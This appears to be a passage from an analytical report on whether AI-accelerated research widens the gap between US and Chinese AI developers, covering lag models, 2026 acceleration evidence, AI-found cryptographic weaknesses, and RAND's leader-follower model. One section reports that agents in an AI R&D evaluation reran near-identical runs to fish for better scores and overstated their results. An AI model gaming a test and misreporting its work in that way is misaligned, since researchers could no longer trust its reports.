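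But larger models may need larger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its biggest models, the cost of each experiment had risen faster than wages, and the estimate for *σ* fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

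Neither estimate settles the dispute. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of large experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate uses better data, but it changed more than it should have when they accounted for the size of training runs.

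The disagreement is mainly about whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts this well enough, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. If AI kept getting better at such predictions, the supply of chips would limit research less and less.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also lists the chips that run the agents, the chips that train the final model, and data as limits on automated AI research. A large training run can take three months or more, however many agents are available.

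If compute is a bottleneck, automated research would speed up the leader less and so reduce the gap, but the American advantage in chips would matter more. A follower that trains smaller models needs less compute to test ideas for them, but it would run short of compute when it tried to train models as large as the leader's.

### A follower eight months behind

Suppose a follower is eight months behind when the leader's AI crosses a threshold and makes its research four times as fast. Without help from the leader, the follower needs eight months to reach the same threshold. In that time, the leader makes progress that would have taken 32 months at the old pace. The follower's research then speeds up fourfold too, so the gap in progress stays the same size, although the follower is still only eight calendar months behind.

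Now suppose the follower immediately gets half of the leader's gain, perhaps by distilling the leader's models or using them for its own research. It moves at 2.5 times the old pace and reaches the threshold after 3.2 months, by which time the leader has made 12.8 months of progress. From then on both move at the same speed, so the gap stays at 12.8 months of progress and the lag at 3.2 months.

In general, if the initial lag is *L*, the leader speeds up by a factor of *s*, and the follower moves at *v* times the old pace until it reaches the threshold, the lag becomes *L*/*v* and the gap becomes *sL*/*v*. The last column below converts the gap into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at the old pace of 14 points a year.

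| Share of the gain the follower gets at once | Follower's pace | Final lag | Final gap in old-pace progress | Gap in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 8 months | 32 months | 37 |
| A quarter | 1.75 | 4.6 months | 18.3 months | 21 |
| Half | 2.5 | 3.2 months | 12.8 months | 15 |
| All | 4 | 2 months | 8 months | 9 |

Even a follower that gets the full speed-up immediately only keeps the gap from growing. To shrink the gap, it would have to progress faster than the leader. But the gap also stops growing once both countries have passed the threshold, so the dominance doctrine has to assume more than a single speed-up.

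### When the gap keeps growing and when it closes

One such assumption is that the follower gets less out of equally good AI, for example because it has fewer chips. If the follower only doubles its pace on reaching the threshold, while the leader continues at four times the old pace, the gap keeps widening. In the year after the follower crosses the threshold, the gap grows from 32 to 56 months of progress and the lag from 8 to 14 months. A later section explains Sytsma's RAND model of when such a gap stabilises.

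Continuous acceleration also widens the gap, even if the follower benefits as much as the leader. Suppose both start at the old pace when they cross the threshold, with *r* above 1, and the leader reaches ten times that pace after 18 months, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation. If the pace rises as the formula above implies, it is 1/(1 − 0.05*t*) times the old pace after *t* months. When the leader reaches ten times the old pace, a follower that started eight months later is moving at only twice the old pace. The follower is still eight months behind in time, but the gap in progress has grown from eight months' worth at the old pace to about 32, and it is widening faster than ever.

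A temporary speed-up has a very different result. Suppose the fourfold pace lasts until the leader has made four years' worth of progress, which takes 12 months, and the leader then returns to the old pace. Without any spillover, the follower reaches the same point after 20 months, and the gap is back to eight months of progress. But for about nine of those 20 months, the leader is at least two years of ordinary progress ahead, and it could do a lot with that advantage while it lasts.

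Diminishing returns also narrow the gap eventually, but more gradually. If both countries pass through the same capability levels at the same speeds, the gap always equals the leader's progress over the last eight months, which shrinks as the leader slows down.

### Signs of acceleration in 2026

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises what METR found in 11 weeks at Anthropic, where its team examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Its estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

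The finding is some evidence against the strictest view of the compute bottleneck, in which extra labour barely helps. But Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, still thinks compute could plausibly limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. Davidson thinks the METR report makes continuing acceleration more likely, though "it could still go either way".

The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not double until late 2025, perhaps because it began large-scale reinforcement learning later. If so, Anthropic sped up because a follower adopted the leader's method about a year late, and automated AI research played little part. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late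 2025, but it had access to evidence that outsiders can't check.

The change is much sharper in OpenAI's data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses how well 13 OpenAI models predicted unseen code after pretraining, the first stage of training. The prediction error, or loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

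This does not mean that AI research became seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of compute all at once. Loss also doesn't reflect the later stages of training. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

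Companies' own figures suggest that AI now does a large share of AI research and development work. Anthropic says that AI wrote over 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. Chan and colleagues cite figures in which the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Google reports that its staff use AI in almost all work that involves writing code.

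More code doesn't mean proportionally more progress. Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that this implies coding agents have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. A company as a whole may gain less if its researchers have to wait for chips.

Under Anthropic's safety policy, progress is "dramatically accelerated" if it is twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it might soon meet this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company already has.

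### What agents still can't do

AI agents are much worse at inventing methods than at writing code. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's InnovationEval, in which agents had to find a new training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models had never seen the paper, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance gave them better scores, and Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The final write-ups overstated the results, so a researcher who relied on such agents would have to spend time checking their work.

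The newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the paper in training, and GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding its method. Neither model matched the paper's result, and neither did Claude Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the text. This matters for followers because they have to rebuild published methods. Agents may eventually make copying much faster, but in this test they could not reliably reproduce a method even with the paper's text available. However, the test covered only one method, and the companies have stronger models internally.

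Most tests of automated AI research use tasks with easily checked answers, and *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that this makes them too narrow. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

These failures are compatible with a doubling of Anthropic's pace, because agents with no good ideas can still help researchers test more of their own ideas.

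### What reaches the follower, and when

There is less evidence about automation at Chinese companies, and some of it comes from their rivals. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to research model design and that SenseTime used it to run training. If so, some Chinese developers got part of the American speed-up almost immediately. Kimi K3's skill at writing code for AI chips suggests that Chinese developers can also automate some engineering with their own models. This evidence doesn't show how much faster their research has become.

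A leader can delay such spillovers by using a model internally before selling it. If the follower in the eight-month example gets half of the leader's gain, but only after three months, it spends those months at the old pace and then needs two more to reach the threshold. The final lag is five months instead of 3.2, and the gap is 20 months of progress instead of 12.8.

Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview three and a half months before the public got a model about as strong. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's recent acceleration is much harder to see in its public models alone. The article also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do. A follower that rents the same model would therefore get much less research out of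 it.

Leading companies also try to keep their findings secret from rivals. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI was more open about its loss figures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that publishing them would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

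### Slowing down on purpose

A leader can also give up part of its lead voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei proposed a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

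The six-week delay will probably have little effect on the American lead. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December 2026 that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay. OpenAI's best model is roughly level with Anthropic's, so the United States would stay near the frontier even if Anthropic stopped for longer.

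A compulsory wait for every American company would reduce the country's lead more. In the eight-month example without spillovers, suppose the leader waits three months before using its new AI for research, but the follower doesn't wait when it gets its own. The gap settles at 23 months of progress instead of 32, and the lag at just under six months instead of eight. If the follower also waits three months, the gap returns to 32 months of progress and the lag to eight months.

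The wait hurts a leader far more if its lead is short. If the follower starts only three months behind, it reaches the threshold just as the leader's wait ends. The leader is then ahead by three months of progress at the old pace, which takes less than a month at the new one. Raschka estimated that Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged the best American models by 93 days, so how much of the American lead survives could depend on whether China would also wait.

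Pachocki has proposed limits on capability instead of fixed delays. Each company would stop at a common limit, based partly on loss, until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough to go further. A follower could keep improving while the leader waited at the limit, and might catch up completely. But the leader could move on first if it were better at safety research.

Such a limit might also hide part of the gap. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A leader waiting at the limit could keep using reinforcement learning to improve its models, or look for better training methods to use once the limit rose. The follower might then match the leader's loss and still have much weaker AI.

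## Which AI discoveries of 2026 were published and which were withheld

AI also speeds up research outside AI, and other countries benefit from a discovery only if they hear about it. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a landmark result in theoretical computer science, and other researchers simplified the work within days. On 5 December, both companies announced that they had found weaknesses in cryptography in current use and would keep their methods secret.

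### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The logic puzzle 3-SAT is to decide whether *n* variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves three of the variables. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that every method of solving 3-SAT needs time that grows like 2^(*cn*) for some *c* above zero. Both companies' AI models found methods that need less time.

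The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's method takes roughly 2^(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*) steps, ignoring constants. Many other results about hard problems relied on the hypothesis and have now lost that support, although they may still be true.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October | An internal Claude model finds the core of Anthropic's method |
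| 26 October | OpenAI publishes its refutation, with a computer-checked proof |
| By 27 October | Anthropic publishes its own refutation |
| By 28 October | Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each post a simpler proof |
| By 28 November | Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass post an elementary proof of 18 pages |

The first date comes from Anthropic, which reports that the model had no human input at that step. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) quotes Mazor and Pass as saying that the main ideas were their own, but that they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and try out constructions. They could build on the result without OpenAI's internal model, though they still used an American AI.

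A published proof can still be hard to understand. On 6 October OpenAI released 712 mathematics papers at once, and many readers complained about the writing. Fortnow replied in *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that first versions of human proofs are often messy too, and that readers can now ask an AI for help. A country with few mathematicians could therefore get more out of published proofs than it used to, as long as it has access to a good model.

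The refutation has almost no practical use so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which no computer could store. Fortnow adds that the refutation gives nothing new for some other famous problems, such as finding a travelling salesman's shortest route. The result spread quickly, but it didn't make any country richer or stronger, and the companies had little reason to hide it.

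### The cryptography announcement

Much of the internet relies on cryptography that is secure only while certain mathematical problems remain too hard to solve. NIST, the US standards agency, has published "post-quantum" standards based on different problems, chosen to withstand future quantum computers.

On 2 December, the NSA (America's signals intelligence agency) and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA also told operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography.

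Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models "in recent months". The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and moved up their own adoption of those standards to the first half of 2027.

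Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse called the discovery new and valid but saw "no immediate threat". The prime minister's office agreed with the NSA's assessment, according to *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026).

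Whitehouse didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which would remain "the domain of national security". That should be more reassuring to bank customers than to foreign governments, because an attack too difficult for criminals might still be possible for an intelligence agency. There is no public evidence that any agency can use it.

Some companies also knew more than the public did. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, as saying his company had been briefed. Cloudflare, Apple, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined Anthropic and OpenAI in urging everyone to switch as soon as possible, but their signatures don't show how much each company knew.

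Anthropic withheld only some of its findings about cryptography. On 30 November it had published separate research on a theoretical quantum attack on the cryptography meant to replace today's. Publishing it did little harm, since nobody has a quantum computer powerful enough for such attacks, and it gave cryptographers time to respond.

### What other countries can know and do

Outsiders know that there is a mathematical weakness in something currently in use, but it is unclear which algorithms are affected. Prince advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common families, is affected. But Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) says the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

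This uncertainty is a problem for a government that designs its own cryptography. For example, China's SM2 standard uses elliptic curves, and China can't tell from the public statements whether SM2 is safe.

Any country can still protect itself without knowing the secret, because the post-quantum standards are public. Whitehouse said that about 70 percent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, and that people with up-to-date devices will get it automatically. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) also advises organisations to design systems whose algorithms they can replace quickly, because cryptography is changing faster than before. Replacing algorithms quickly is easier for a country with modern software and plenty of engineers than for one that runs old systems.

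Switching also can't protect messages that someone has already recorded. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt it later. A country that learns of the weakness years from now might still be able to read what others sent in 2026.

Foreign researchers can also look for the weakness themselves, since they know from the announcement that it exists, much as other governments knew after Hiroshima that an atomic bomb was possible. People can sometimes detect secret work even without an announcement. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin.

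### How long a secret lasts

The refutations in October suggest that close rivals can reach the same result at almost the same time. Anthropic's model had the core of its method ten days before OpenAI published, so it can't have copied OpenAI's paper. But the two efforts were not completely separate. OpenAI's 712 papers may have encouraged its competitors to try famous problems, and rumours travel between companies in the same city.

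The evidence from the cryptography case is weaker. The two companies wrote that they had "separately found weaknesses", but they may not have found the same ones. They also have models similar to each other's and far more chips than their Chinese rivals. Two American discoveries close together therefore don't prove that a Chinese company is about to make a third.

Simultaneous discovery is common in science. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases, including calculus, in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). However, such a list can't show how likely simultaneous discovery is, because it leaves out discoveries that only one person made.

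In cryptography, Clifford Cocks worked out a version of RSA in 1973 at GCHQ, a British intelligence agency. GCHQ kept it secret, but Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented RSA independently in 1977. A powerful technique for attacking ciphers stayed secret much longer. IBM researchers knew of it by 1974 but kept quiet after talking to the NSA, and academics published it only around 1990.

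Data on software flaws give a rough estimate of how often others find a secret. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND report, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied a private collection of unpublished flaws and found that outsiders had publicly disclosed about 5.7 percent of them after a year. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used other data and estimated that 15 to 20 percent of flaws are rediscovered within a year. Britain wants its most important systems to switch by the end of 2030. If these rates applied for the four years until then, a discovery would have a 79 percent chance of staying secret at the lowest rate and a 41 percent chance at the highest.

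Those rates are probably too low for the cryptographic weaknesses. They come from a time when people did nearly all the searching, and AI lets a rival try many more ideas. The RAND figure also excludes flaws that another government found and kept secret. If finding the weaknesses mainly requires a model as good as the ones that first found them, and Chinese developers remain four to eight months behind, a Chinese developer could find them by about August 2027.

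That date could easily be too early, since Chinese models may be further behind in research mathematics than in general, and a search might take more chips than a Chinese company can spare. But it is better to plan around that date than to hope nobody else will look. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own switch before then, but many organisations that follow the British timetable will not.

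### Results from models built elsewhere

The refutations and the cryptographic findings all came from American companies. The best-known mathematical achievements of Chinese models are in competitions, whose problems already have solutions. In late 2025, for example, DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a hard contest for university students.

Competition results don't show that a model can solve open problems, and Kimi K3's lag on FrontierMath suggests that Chinese models are weaker at research-level mathematics. Chinese companies also have fewer chips for running large teams of agents, which can keep working on a problem after a single model would have stopped. The gap in discoveries may therefore be wider than the gap in test scores.

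Chinese researchers might not publicly announce a discovery in cryptography. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their network products to the government within 48 hours, and have restricted what anyone may publish before a fix is available. Those rules might not cover a mathematical weakness, but a company that found one would have good reason to tell the Chinese government first, as the American companies told theirs.

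### How much countries gain from foreign research

Economists have tried to measure what countries gain from research done elsewhere. In *International R&D Spillovers* (1995), David Coe and Elhanan Helpman compared 22 countries between 1971 and 1990, using an equation that in simplified form is

ln *F* = *a* + *b* ln *S*ᵈ + *cm* ln *S*ᶠ

Here *F* is productivity, *S*ᵈ is the country's accumulated spending on research, *S*ᶠ is that of its trading partners, and *m* is imports as a share of GDP. They estimated *c* at about 0.29, and *b* at about 0.23 for the seven largest economies and about 0.08 for the others.

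By these numbers, a 10 percent increase in foreign research would raise productivity by 1.4 percent in a country whose imports equal half its GDP, but by only 0.3 percent in one whose imports equal a tenth. The same increase in domestic research would add about 0.7 percent in a small economy and 2.3 percent in a large one. Small, open economies therefore depend most on foreign research. Coe and Helpman concluded that about a quarter of the total benefit of research in the seven largest economies went to their trading partners.

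Later work weakened part of this case. In *Are International R&D Spillovers Trade-Related?* (1998), Wolfgang Keller replaced the real trading partners with random ones and often found even larger spillovers, so the equation can't show that knowledge travels with imports. In 1999, Chihwa Kao, Min-Hsien Chiang and Bangtian Chen used a statistical method better suited to data with long trends, and the effect of foreign research was no longer clear. But Coe, Helpman and Alexander Hoffmaister found the effect again in *International R&D Spillovers and Institutions* (2009), with data up to 2004. Countries where universities were good or doing business was easy gained more.

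In *International Technology Diffusion: Theory and Measurement* (1999), Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum used patents to trace where inventors expected their ideas to be useful. They estimated that foreign research contributes about two-thirds as much to a country's productivity as the same amount of domestic research. The United States got about 60 percent of its productivity growth from its own research, compared with about 35 percent for Japan and less than 20 percent for West Germany, France and Britain. In a 2004 survey of the field, Keller put the foreign share at 90 percent or more for most countries.

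The exact shares depend on the model, but in all the studies, most countries rely heavily on foreign ideas. The studies cover decades in which universities published their results and companies often patented theirs, which also makes an invention public. If AI companies keep more of their discoveries secret, countries that rely on foreign ideas will gain less than these estimates suggest, and the United States will lose least because it relies most on its own research.

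In Eaton and Kortum's model, all countries eventually grow at the same rate, and those that adopt ideas sooner are more productive. As a simplification, suppose a follower gets every idea *T* years after the leader, whose productivity grows at rate *g*. The follower's productivity is then *e*^(−*gT*) times the leader's. With 2 percent growth and a five-year delay, it is 90 percent of the leader's. If AI raised growth to 10 percent and the delay stayed the same, the ratio would fall to 61 percent. Cutting the delay to six months would then raise it to 95 percent.

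Publication can shorten the delay that much only for ideas that people can use as soon as they read them, such as a proof or a faster algorithm. A better chip or jet engine also takes factories and experience, and even a published drug formula needs laboratories, clinical trials and a manufacturer. AI's most striking discoveries of 2026 were in mathematics and computing, where a computer can check an answer quickly, so many of them could spread at once.

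Such ideas are also the hardest to protect once others learn of them. A government that learned how to exploit a weakness in cryptography might need only computers to do it. A leading country therefore has the most reason to hide the useful discoveries that countries behind it could copy most easily.

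## RAND's model of a leader and a follower

Better AI, wider use of it and more chips can each help a country gain the other two. Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage*, which RAND published in February 2026, combines these links in a mathematical model of one leader and one follower. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a self-reinforcing lead that grows until no policy available to the follower can restore the balance in time to matter. The lead kept growing in about four-fifths of the simulations, but that share depends mostly on the values Sytsma chose for one parameter.

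### The two main equations

The model concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do any job a person can. It follows four gaps between the countries:

| Symbol | What the gap measures |
|---|---|
| Δ*x* | Technology quality, or how much each worker produces, human or AI |
| Δ*z* | Deployment, or how much labour AI adds to the economy |
| Δ*h* | Hardware for running AI |
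| Δ*y* | Income per head |

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means the countries are equal, 0.5 means the leader is 65 percent ahead, and 4.6 means the leader's level is 100 times the follower's. If investment responds quickly to productivity, Δ*y* = Δ*x* + Δ*z*, so a leader with twice the technology and three times the deployment ends up six times as rich.

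Without hardware limits, and once any head start has worn off, two equations determine what happens:

dΔ*x*/d*t* = *λx* Δ*x* + *β* Δ*z*

dΔ*z*/d*t* = *ρ* Δ*x* + *λz* Δ*z*

The parameter *λx* describes how a technology gap affects its own growth. If it is negative, the follower's copying closes the gap (at −0.14, the gap halves every five years). If it is positive, the leader uses its better AI to build still better AI, and the gap widens by itself. The parameter *λz* describes the same effect for the deployment gap, and Sytsma always sets it to a negative value. The other two parameters link the gaps. Wider use produces data and experience that improve the technology (*β*), and better technology is worth using more widely (*ρ*).

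A lead fades only if both of these conditions hold:

*λx* + *λz* < 0 and *λx* × *λz* > *βρ*

The second condition can fail even when each gap would close in isolation. In what Sytsma calls a development flywheel, wider use improves the technology, which in turn widens use, faster than the follower can copy. Neither condition depends on the size of the lead, so a country three months ahead and a country two years ahead face the same eventual outcome, though the second reaches it sooner.

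In the long run both gaps grow or shrink at the same yearly rate, which is the larger eigenvalue of the two equations. When *λx* and *λz* have the same value *λ*, that rate is *λ* + √(*βρ*). This makes it easy to check three of Sytsma's example scenarios by hand:

- In the "scaling wall", the rate is −0.25 + √(0.05 × 0.1) = −0.18, so the gaps halve about every four years.
- In the "development flywheel", it is −0.2 + √(0.9 × 0.9) = 0.7, so they double every year.
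- In the "stable gap", it is −0.15 + √(0.2 × 0.4) = 0.13, so they double about every five years.

The gaps are logarithms, so doubling a gap squares the ratio between leader and follower. A leader three times ahead would later be nine times ahead, then 81 times. Under these two equations, only a shortage of hardware keeps the "stable gap" from growing.

### How hardware can limit a lead or feed it

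A leader needs chips to run all the AI it wants to use. When its lead in deployment exceeds its lead in hardware, the model pulls deployment back, and only the AI that actually runs produces useful experience. The hardware gap has its own equation:

dΔ*h*/d*t* = *μ* Δ*y* + *λh* Δ*h*

Here *λh* is negative, because the follower builds data centres too, and *μ* is how strongly a lead in income turns into a lead in hardware. This creates a longer loop. A richer country buys more chips and runs more AI, learns from running it, improves its technology and gets richer still. If hardware is the limit and investment responds quickly, this loop widens the lead when

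*βμ* > *λx* (*λh* + *μ*)

In the "stable gap", the left side is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010 and the right side is −0.15 × (−0.15 + 0.05) = 0.015, so the lead shrinks, though it would take about 30 years to halve. In the "development flywheel", the figures are 0.09 and 0.02, so the lead still grows, but far more slowly than before. The long-run rates for all four scenarios are:

| Scenario | Yearly rate without a hardware limit | Yearly rate with the limit |
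|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.18 | −0.22 |
| Stable gap | +0.13 | −0.02 |
| Development flywheel | +0.70 | +0.15 |
| Intelligence explosion | +0.14 | +0.14 |

In the last scenario, technology is self-reinforcing (*λx* = 0.1), but the links between technology and use are weak. The scenario's two rates are the same because the leader's hardware grows faster than its need for hardware.

The hardware limit might not restrain the United States at first. The country has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so in this model a chip shortage would hold back its lead in deployment only once that lead was also about sevenfold. Until then, the lead would grow under the "stable gap" values.

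### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values for most parameters. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and the model then ran until year 20. Investment responded quickly in half the runs and slowly in the other half.

On average across these settings, the lead faded in 21 percent of runs. In 51 percent, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower, which requires its economy to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year for 20 years. In the remaining 28 percent, the lead was still growing but had not reached that size. "Decisive" is a strong word for the lead in that group, since the leaders were on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years.

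A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often leads faded. With quick investment, 46 percent of runs reached a 100-fold gap when the head start was three months, compared with 62 percent when it was two years.

Technology reinforced itself in 96 percent of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap. The hardware loop produced the gap in 80 of the other 82 runs. The flywheel alone produced it in only two, because hardware soon limits a fast-growing lead in deployment. In a summary for RAND's newsletter on AGI, Sytsma gives the median time to a 100-fold gap as about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it.

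The simulations also tested what a follower could do. In "full-stack denial", it restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains and slows its research. In "ecosystem containment", it persuades other countries not to use the leader's AI. The follower acts when the leader is five times as rich. The table shows how often this prevented a 100-fold gap that would otherwise have occurred:

| Policy | Strength | Self-reinforcing technology | Other causes |
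|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

When the follower acted earlier, strong denial worked in about 25 percent of the self-reinforcing cases instead of 12 percent. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The evidence for this is weaker where technology does not reinforce itself, because strength made a very large difference in those cases and the strong policy worked about equally well over a range of early starting points.

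The policies may also do poorly against self-reinforcing technology because they are mild. Even strong denial lowers *λx* by only 0.06, while the simulations use values of *λx* up to 0.5. A cut of 0.06 would make *λx* negative in 12 percent of the positive draws, and the medium and weak versions of the policy would do so in 8 and 4 percent. These shares are close to the success rates in the test. The match is partly luck, since the runs in this test are not an even sample, but it suggests that the results mainly reflect the size of the cut. The simulations did not include an agreement to limit automated AI research, which could lower *λx* by much more.

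### How much depends on one parameter

Sytsma drew *λx* evenly from the range −0.30 to 0.50. Technology reinforces itself when *λx* is positive, as it is in 62.5 percent of the draws (0.50/0.80). Given the values allowed for the other parameters, the gap grows in every one of those draws.

The 21 percent of runs in which the lead faded therefore all came from the other 37.5 percent of draws, and the lead faded in more than half of those draws. The share of runs with a fading lead would rise to about 31 percent if *λx* could go no higher than 0.25, and to about 56 percent if it could not be positive. Neither the 21 percent nor the 51 percent should be used as a forecast probability.

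The same parameter explains nearly all the extreme gaps. About 2,500 runs would have had a positive *λx*, and 1,942 of them (78 percent) ended in a 100-fold gap, compared with 82 (about 5 percent) of the other 1,500 or so. The simulated outcome therefore depends mostly on whether automated AI research is assumed to give the leader a lasting gain over its rivals.

### Where the upper limit comes from

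No historical technology shows what a positive *λx* should be, so Sytsma derived the upper limit from Eth and Davidson's estimates of how far automation could speed up AI software. Software efficiency doubles about every six months, which is 1.4 a year on a logarithmic scale. If automation makes this four times as fast and only the leader has it, the leader gains an extra 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 a year. Sytsma then multiplies by two fractions:

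0.5 × 0.25 × 4.2 ≈ 0.53

The first fraction is the share of software progress that counts towards technology quality. Earlier research offers some support for it, attributing 40 to 60 percent of AI progress to better algorithms. The second is the share of the extra speed that stays with the leader after rivals copy what they can. Sytsma offers no separate evidence for it, although how much rivals can copy is the point in dispute. If the leader kept a tenth of the extra speed, the limit would be about 0.2, and if it kept half, the limit would be about 1.

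A more basic problem is that the model treats a constant rate as a feedback. The calculation gives 0.53 as the amount the gap should widen each year, whatever its present size. The equation uses this number as *λx*, which multiplies the gap, so the gap widens faster as it grows. The two rates match only when the gap equals 1.

Suppose the gap starts at 0.5. If it widens by a steady 0.5 a year, it reaches 5.5 after ten years, and the leader's technology is about 245 times as good as the follower's. If *λx* is 0.5 instead, the gap reaches 74 over the same period, and the ratio is a number with 33 digits. A positive *λx* can still be reasonable if AI progress keeps accelerating, but this calculation doesn't show how large it should be.

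The ranges for *β* and *ρ* also favour growing leads. Sytsma draws both from 0 to 1 and acknowledges that there is no evidence to narrow these ranges. At the midpoints their product is 0.25, whereas the largest value that *λx* × *λz* can take when both are negative is 0.30 × 0.36, or about 0.11. A typical draw therefore fails the second condition for a fading lead, and only the hardware limit can then make the lead fade.

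Other assumptions in the model favour the follower. Sytsma assumes that gaps in deployment close if left alone, but Comin and Mestieri found that rich and poor countries had grown further apart over two centuries in how much they use technologies.

The measured gap between American and Chinese models has both shrunk and grown faster than any of these values allow. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, it shrank by almost nine-tenths between September 2023 and January 2025. In RAND's model, that is a decline of about 1.6 a year, over five times the fastest that *λx* can produce alone. The gap then tripled in ten months. These figures depend on the dates of a few model releases, so they can't replace Sytsma's ranges, but they are a reason to distrust any constant rate.

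### Growing gaps with a constant lag

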